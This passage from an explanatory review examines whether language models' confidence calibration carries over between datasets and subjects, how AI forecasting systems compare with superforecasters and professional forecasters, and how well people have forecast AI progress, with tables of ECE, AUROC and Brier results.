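Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the stated confidence is $p$. The earlier decomposition of the Brier score gives an expected penalty of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p=q$. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty in this way. If $q$ is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between $p$ and $c$ would not be proper, because its expected value would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

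The reward for right answers is still necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. When the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its chance of being right, the full reward averages $q^2$, so it rises with accuracy.

A proper reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything useful about individual questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with several proper rewards. One version of their 30-billion-parameter model had to state its confidence before reasoning. On new mathematics problems, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

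The model's results on other datasets suggest that it had learned to give a confidence of about 80% for every answer. That was close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it got 5% right and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.76.

### From easy questions to hard ones, and back

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports an asymmetry similar to the one in the worked example. The study used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, which has the same kind of problems with larger numbers. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of GSM8K right but only 35% of GSMHard. Qwen3 4B got 94% and 70%.

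The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the other, and did the same with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a curve where accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The table gives ECE, calculated from the published errors and changes.

| Correction moved | Before | With temperature | With isotonic regression |
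|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K to GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama, GSMHard to GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, GSM8K to GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, GSMHard to GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Every correction fitted on the easier set improved calibration on the harder one, GSMHard, but much less than a correction fitted on GSMHard did. Isotonic regression fitted on GSMHard, for example, reduced Llama's calibration error there to 0.06. Three of the four corrections fitted on GSMHard made calibration worse on the easier set. The two sets require nearly the same reasoning, so similar reasoning isn't enough to ensure that a correction fitted on one set works on another.

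Moving a correction between models can be even riskier. When Ma and colleagues took the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K and applied it to Llama on the same problems, Llama's ECE rose by 0.66, to about 0.82. Since Llama got 82% of the problems right, its confidence must have fallen almost to zero. It could fall that far because the temperature spread the probability over thousands of possible tokens. With only two options, confidence in the top answer can't fall below 50%.

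Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions. With temperatures fitted on questions from the same collection, the models' ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06. Temperatures fitted on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, improved calibration for two models (from 0.11 to 0.06 and from 0.34 to 0.27) but worsened it for the other two (from 0.18 to 0.25 and from 0.06 to 0.10). Alpaca's answers are written out in words, so both the format and the subject changed, and either change could explain the failures.

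Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for these adjustments in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They fitted Platt scaling for five models on each of three datasets: the MMLU exam, the SQuAD 2.0 reading comprehension test, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In one version, a model's confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. A language model then rewrote each answer with phrases like "probably" to match the adjusted confidence, and three other models judged how confident the result sounded.

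In that version, corrections from a different dataset reduced calibration error by 30 to 62% on average. Some worked better than the dataset's own correction. For example, the correction from TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62%, while MMLU's own reduced it by 50%. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset on which models are only slightly miscalibrated gives a weak signal to learn from, so a correction from a dataset with a stronger bias can work better if the bias is in the same direction.

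This explanation is compatible with the failures Ma and colleagues found. A correction that lowers confidence will help in any subject where the model is very overconfident, even if that subject has nothing else in common with the one the correction was learned on. It does harm where the model was already close to calibrated, as on GSM8K.

### Cutoffs for declining to answer

Some systems need only a cutoff below which the model declines to answer. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs for multiple-choice questions so that at most 10% of the answers a model gave would be wrong. When they changed the mix of question groups, the error rate with a single cutoff for all questions exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

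Salem and colleagues then grouped questions by subject and difficulty and set a separate cutoff for each group. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models no longer broke the limit in any trial, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. When the researchers stopped grouping by difficulty, the limit was broken in 11% of trials, the same as with a single cutoff. So a cutoff that ignores difficulty is unreliable even within one benchmark.

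### Training a model to state its confidence

Training could carry over better than a fixed adjustment, because a model can learn which features of a question or answer should lower its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model the same questions several times and recorded how often its answers agreed. They then measured its accuracy at each level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence in a single reply.

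The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. Training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE by an average of 0.57 on new questions from the same datasets, but by an average of only 0.03 on three datasets not used in training, which covered misconceptions, medicine and law.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
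| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Training helped more on sets where the model's calibration started out worse, and it made calibration worse on TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the model had partly learned to lower its confidence on every answer. Its ECE on the training subjects was between 0.41 and 0.75 before training, so it had a lot of overconfidence to remove. But AUROC improved on all three new sets, and lowering every confidence equally can't raise AUROC, so the model must also have learned something about which answers to doubt.

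### From mathematics to facts

In the CALIBER method, a model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it answers. The reward compares the first figure with the share of the model's repeated attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues trained models on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They also ran their own version of RLCR for comparison. The table gives ECE for the 7-billion-parameter model.

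| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| CALIBER | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Both calibration rewards clearly improved calibration outside mathematics, and the larger 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. By contrast, training on mathematics with a reward based only on correctness barely changed calibration there but made it much worse on GPQA.

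The gains didn't always include better discrimination. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.58 before training and 0.59 after CALIBER, so its confidence had fallen without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on GPQA and from 0.60 to 0.86 on TriviaQA.

Even the improved results on SimpleQA were poor. The smaller model got about 5% of the questions right, and its Brier score after CALIBER was 0.16. If it had assigned 5% confidence to every answer, it would have had a better score of about 0.05.

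Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, describe CoCal, a method that estimates confidence with a small separate network instead of the model itself. The network uses the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, to predict whether an answer is right. It learns from the right and wrong answers the model produces during its ordinary training on mathematics. The researchers tested CoCal with Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions.

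| Method | ECE on mathematics | ECE on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RLCR, rerun by Ni and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.35 |

CoCal and RLCR were almost equally well calibrated on mathematics, but only CoCal stayed well calibrated on facts. RLCR's calibration partly carried over, since the ECE of the model's stated confidence on factual questions was lower than the 0.61 measured after ordinary training. CoCal is limited in practice because it needs access to the model's hidden states and doesn't change the model's stated confidence.

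A good result on the training subject is therefore a poor guide to which method will work elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also found this when they swapped CALIBER's two rewards, scoring the model's confidence before reasoning against a single answer and its final confidence against the success rate. The swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on mathematics (from 0.028 to 0.024) but made it much worse on SimpleQA (from 0.30 to 0.53).

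### A method that didn't cross between kinds of reasoning

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also read hidden states, but before the model answered, to avoid the computation needed to write an answer. Kale first trained a predictor on hidden states recorded after the model had answered, then trained a second predictor to match the first one's estimates using only hidden states from before the answer. Kale tested this method on five models and nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics.

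The method carried over to new datasets within the same category. With 500 training examples, the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.25 and 0.31, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for a simpler predictor trained directly on right and wrong answers. The gain was small, and an ECE of 0.25 is still bad. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the models' average ECE was between 0.16 and 0.23.

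Kale found no stable pattern of transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The method sometimes helped but didn't consistently beat the simpler predictor. Kale concludes that these predictors carry over mainly between datasets that need similar reasoning.

CoCal transferred from mathematics to factual questions, so this isn't true of every method that reads hidden states. Kale's predictor did not see an answer and learned from at most a few hundred examples, whereas CoCal read the finished answer and learned from repeated attempts at about 40,000 problems. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Perhaps the signs that a question is difficult vary more between subjects than the signs that an answer is wrong.

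### What decides whether it works?

Whether calibration transfers seems to depend more on how overconfident the model is on the new dataset than on the dataset's subject. Corrections learned on GSMHard often failed on GSM8K, which is very similar but easier. Calibration training on mathematics helped with trivia, a very different subject, in Finlay and colleagues' models, which were heavily overconfident in both. A model's initial overconfidence on a dataset, and so how much correction it needs, depends a lot on the dataset's difficulty.

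Jin and colleagues also found that calibration training can fail to carry over between datasets with a similar subject and the same format. They trained four models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. One established method of calibration training raised the average calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.08 to 0.11, even after they tuned it separately for each model. Their own method, which discourages a model from concentrating too much probability on one answer, reduced the average to 0.07.

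Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve the models' confidence ratings for single answers, and training on ratings didn't improve their comparisons. So a model doesn't seem to learn one general sense of its own reliability that it can express in any form.

When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on both ratings and comparisons, its ratings on the new subjects improved more than they did after training on ratings alone. Its ECE fell to 0.15 in both medicine and law. Training on both tasks improved Llama's ratings too, but made its comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

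Some evidence suggests that varied training data helps. Models that Steyvers and colleagues trained to compare questions from only one dataset improved little or not at all on the others. Ni and colleagues trained a network just like CoCal's, on the same problems and the same number of answers, but took all the answers from the finished model. This network's ECE on factual questions was 0.18, compared with 0.10 for CoCal, which was trained on answers from every stage of the model's training. The finished model makes fewer mistakes, so its answers offer less to learn from.

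Variety of subjects can't be essential, though, because CALIBER and CoCal were both trained only on mathematics. A wide range of difficulty may be enough. To separate the effects of subject and difficulty, researchers could divide mathematics and law questions into easy and hard halves, fit a correction on one of the four groups and test it on the other three, but none of these studies did so.

### Averages can hide failures

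Average calibration can improve while calibration on one subject gets worse. After training, GPT-4.1-mini's average ECE fell, but its ECE on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, rose. Training on both tasks made the rise smaller, but TruthfulQA ECE was still 0.13, up from 0.10 before training.

CoCal's average of 0.10 on factual questions also combines errors in opposite directions. On SQuAD, the network's confidence averaged 35% and the model got 32% of the questions right. On WebQuestions, the network's confidence averaged 44% and the model got 57% right. Lowering confidence further would help a little on SQuAD and do more damage on WebQuestions.

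A method that improves calibration can also reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues' method lowered the ECE of one model, Mistral 7B, from 0.34 to 0.08 on the exam questions, but the model's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%.

A small sample from the new subject can reveal such problems and may be enough for a simple correction. Ma and colleagues found that 50 questions with known answers were enough to improve calibration substantially. Subjects where the model was usually right required more questions, because a small random sample contained too few of its mistakes.

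## Does a model that knows what it knows also forecast well?

An exam question has a settled answer, so a model's confidence only has to reflect what the model knows. A forecast also has to reflect randomness in the event itself, so even a perfect forecaster would often give a probability like 60%. The right forecast for a fair coin toss, for example, is 50% however much the forecaster knows. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove.

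Most forecasts are uncertain both because the forecaster lacks some information and because the outcome isn't settled. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. It may have missed the governor's latest speech. But the committee hasn't voted yet, so even someone who had read everything would be unsure. A model could be good at noticing gaps in its knowledge and still misjudge how often committees surprise people.

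The reverse is possible too. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". A program that gave every one of them a 33% chance of "yes" would have been calibrated.

### Confidence in a forecast

The obvious test would score the same models on exam questions and forecasts, then check whether those better calibrated on one are better calibrated on the other. None of the studies discussed here does this, but Dai and colleagues come close by applying a measure of self-knowledge to forecasts. The measure comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who had models judge whether their own answers were true and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Dai and colleagues had models say whether an event would happen, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

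On 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, forecasts read from token probabilities gave three open models an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22 to 0.27. When the same models stated a probability instead, their ECE was 0.11 to 0.16. The two methods were almost equally good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.66. The token probabilities were too extreme because the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, the same problem that Michael and colleagues described for exam questions. The difference in ECE therefore reflects how confidence was measured, and it doesn't show that self-knowledge and forecasting are unrelated.

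Dai and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in each forecast, and found that higher confidence didn't generally go with lower Brier scores. This is an unfair test of self-knowledge, because Brier scores also depend on how predictable the event is. A model that is rightly certain a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads will score 0.25, while one that is unsure about giving an unlikely event a 5% chance will usually score close to 0.

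The researchers' own measure of uncertainty did track the errors. They trained a small model to read a question and another model's forecast, and to return a spread of plausible probabilities (a mixture of beta distributions). A wider spread went with worse scores. But for a single beta distribution with mean $m$ and parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the variance is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1},$$

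and $m(1-m)$ is exactly the Brier score we should expect from a calibrated forecast of $m$. The spread would therefore tend to rise with the errors even if it added nothing to the forecast itself. A better test would take forecasts with the same stated probability and check whether the more confident ones were closer to the observed frequency.

In one study, DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence was among the better guides to which of its MMLU answers were right. But when Lu (2025) tested 12 models on Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 came tenth. This is very weak evidence that judging one's own answers and forecasting are separate skills, because it covers only one model and compares different measures from separate studies.

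### Forecasts in different subjects

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, directly compared models' forecasts across subjects. They gave four models 150 questions about events in the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. The models answered once without help and once with up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. The table gives ECE for two of the models.

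| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The table leaves out GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 because some of the published scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 is reported to have got 88% of the geopolitical questions right with a Brier score of 0.40. If the same probabilities produced both figures, the worst possible score would be 0.34, which would require a probability of 50% on every question it got right and 100% on the wrong answer to every other question.

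The likely cause is a confusion between confidence in an answer and the probability of an event. Karkar and Chopra asked models for a yes or no and a "confidence", then scored that number as the probability of "yes". A "no" with 90% confidence would therefore count as a forecast that the event had a 90% chance of happening. Their examples include a "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, so the models seem to have sometimes given the probability of "yes" and sometimes their confidence in the answer. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude are at least possible, but the same mistake may have affected them.

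The categories are also very small, which inflates ECE. With 25 forecasts of about 70% in five equal bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.17 by chance, as high as several of the figures in the table. Geopolitics stands out in accuracy, since all four models got 84% to 88% right without news, compared with 40% to 56% in finance. But they all answered the same 25 geopolitics questions, so an easy set would have raised all four scores.

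News made little difference overall, with average accuracy going from 64% to 62%. Accuracy rose for all four models in finance, but in technology it fell for three and stayed the same for the fourth. In one case, a model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, then switched to "no" because the news snippets it was given were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym.

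Lu used a larger set of 464 questions and gave every model summaries of news articles. Nearly all the models had better (lower) Brier scores on politics than on economics. Lu writes that all of them did, but the published figures show the opposite for GPT-4o-mini. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.128 on politics and 0.174 on economics, and o3 scored 0.120 and 0.135. Both categories had more than 80 questions, but many of the economics questions covered different ranges of the same number, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%, so one surprising inflation figure could worsen the scores on several questions at once.

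These Brier scores don't separate calibration from difficulty, but they can be used to calculate how closely accuracy in one subject correlates with accuracy in another, which the Good Judgment Project studies don't report. Across 11 of the models, scores on politics correlate at 0.92 with scores on economics and 0.88 with those on science and technology. The calculation leaves out o3-pro because its category scores are too high to be consistent with its overall score. Much of this correlation probably reflects general progress, because the newest models were better at most subjects.

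The pattern doesn't hold across all domains. Scores on politics correlate at only 0.14 with scores on the environment, and at −0.39 with scores on arts and recreation. Two of the best models overall, o3 and o4-mini, did worst on arts and recreation. That category had only 16 questions, so these arts results may be due to chance.

Crowds of people may be more evenly calibrated across domains. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that forecasts on about a million questions from four platforms generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

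### One correction for every subject?

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the forecasts of AI bots from two of its quarterly tournaments. Their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The gain of 0.016 is substantial, since an error of about 13 percentage points on every forecast would worsen the score by that much. But the gain is an average over all subjects, so the correction could have made forecasts worse on some of them.

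There is good reason to suspect such cases, because different systems need corrections in opposite directions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that combines forecasts from several AI agents. They found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when the evidence supports 85%, so they used Platt scaling to push the forecasts away from 50%. Dai and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were overconfident, so pushing those further from 50% would make them worse.

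Part of the difference may come from some systems averaging forecasts from agents that have found different evidence, which pulls the result towards the middle, as it does with groups of people. Alur and colleagues suggest another cause, that training on human feedback teaches models to be cautious, but that wouldn't explain why Dai and colleagues' models were overconfident.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a correction carries over to a new source of questions. They fitted Platt scaling on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied it to 3,208 from Kalshi, another prediction market. They did the same with their small question-reading model, using the average of its spread as the corrected forecast. The table gives ECE.

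| | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Question-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B, Kalshi | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B, Kalshi | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Platt scaling improved forecasts on the platforms where it was fitted but made them worse on Kalshi, even though the researchers had chosen similar topics. So a correction can fail when only the platform changes.

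Different base rates may explain this. On Metaculus and Polymarket, Platt scaling raised the smaller model's accuracy from 75% to 82%, so it must have moved many forecasts across the 50% line. If most events on those platforms didn't happen, it would mainly have changed forecasts from "yes" to "no". That shift would go too far on Kalshi if more of the events there happened. The model that reads the question can adjust each forecast differently, which may be why its correction carried over. Dai and colleagues don't report results by subject, so we can't tell whether that correction would carry over from, say, politics to medicine.

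### When the answer leaks

Many forecasting studies are backtests, in which researchers ask models about past events and try to hide the outcomes. The outcomes can leak through a model's training data or its searches. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, with a search tool restricted to articles from before July 2024. A harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" could still return a page that states the outcome, because search tools often misdate pages or miss later updates to them.

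They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked something, but a system may read many results for each question. If it read 20 and leaks were independent, 28% of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share, and many leaks don't reveal the outcome.

If a model already knows the outcomes of a few questions, that can decide a close comparison. On 498 resolved questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Knowing the outcomes of about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce that lead.

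Filtering catches only some leaks. Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag leaks, then checked 502 search records by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean records. More reassuringly, their system was competitive with market prices in a modest sample of open prediction markets, where no outcome existed to leak. Lu made a similar check by collecting news for 130 of the questions on the day each opened. The models did about as well on these as on the rest.

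Leaks make a model's calibration, as well as its accuracy, look better than it is. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of its forecasts of 40 events. It has seen the outcomes of 20 and gets them all right, but it gets only 14 of the other 20 right. The model is therefore right 85% of the time in the backtest, but would be right only 70% of the time in live use. A correction fitted to the backtest would lower its 95% forecasts to 85%, leaving them 15 points overconfident. Leaks could also distort comparisons between subjects, since a model is probably more likely to have seen the outcome of a share price movement than of a diplomatic negotiation.

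### How models now compare with people

Live tests avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. On ForecastBench, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, the benchmark's organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

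The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute statistically adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is sound.

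AI systems matched superforecasters earlier on the benchmark's dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. These reward looking up data and working out base rates. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgment. But forecasters are given the current market price for these questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price, and that Cassi's system and the superforecasters had come closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the price.

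Metaculus has a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}.$$

A negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26, a gap small enough to be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

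Equal scores don't imply equal calibration, or that the bots have caught up in every subject. In spring 2026, when the bots averaged −1.25, Metaculus found that they did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but better on numerical ones (+3.5), though it warns that these samples are small. Comparing subjects would be harder still, because the bots and Pros shared 99 questions that season and the tournament covered 17 categories, an average of about six questions per category.

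## How have people and models with good records done on AI questions?

Tournaments for bots include some questions about AI, but too few to score separately. People have a longer record on AI questions, part of it from superforecasters, who earned that title mainly on geopolitical questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate on those 38 questions as experts answering within their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard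 deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The groups had similar overall scores but differed greatly on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

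| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because one generation of better models could produce all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. However closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors and a slightly better one for the experts'. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four may be the worst misses.

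Superforecasters and experts both expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their underestimates of AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 4.50 and the median expert 3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Expecting faster progress in climate technology because AI had progressed faster than forecast would have made these forecasts worse.

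The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology expect more progress in it than outsiders do. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because AI happened to be the technology that advanced quickly.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The no-change algorithm did well overall because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It presumably did worse than the participants on AI benchmarks, because scores rose by even more than the participants expected. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual,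 and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to believe, but the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So nobody can yet use these scores to choose between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. Luck in a record of at most 38 questions would shrink any real correlation, so accuracy may still matter for long-term judgment.

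Professional forecasters had underestimated AI before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. According to his *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13%, but it was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. They slightly overestimated accuracy at classifying images that someone had subtly altered to fool the system, expecting 70% when the best result was 67%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so many of its participants could have known about the MATH result, but they still underestimated AI progress.

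### People who follow AI closely

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey on what AI would achieve in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people took part, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. So the survey tested AI enthusiasts, few of whom already had a forecasting record.

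The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
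| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in dollars | 16 billion | 30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, 81% of the ranges for benchmarks contained the answer, very close to the intended 80%. For revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. This comparison is close to the fair test described earlier, since the people, format and deadline were the same. It suggests that the group was well calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about AI's effects on the world.

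But everybody was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so the survey provides seven observations and not several hundred. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, the difference might have disappeared. (The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI later corrected the outcome from 66% to 73%.)

The near-perfect forecast of 40% for FrontierMath is also less impressive than it looks, because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

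The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about 6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct starting figure, since tripling 6.4 billion gives only 19.2 billion.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

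People who expected machines to surpass humans after 2030 scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy didn't clearly differ between people with different long-term views.

### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate AI. The survey's participants predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved, and about three times as much public concern as there was. The clearest overestimate is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65%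 as fast as the scenario predicted.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The scenario's authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

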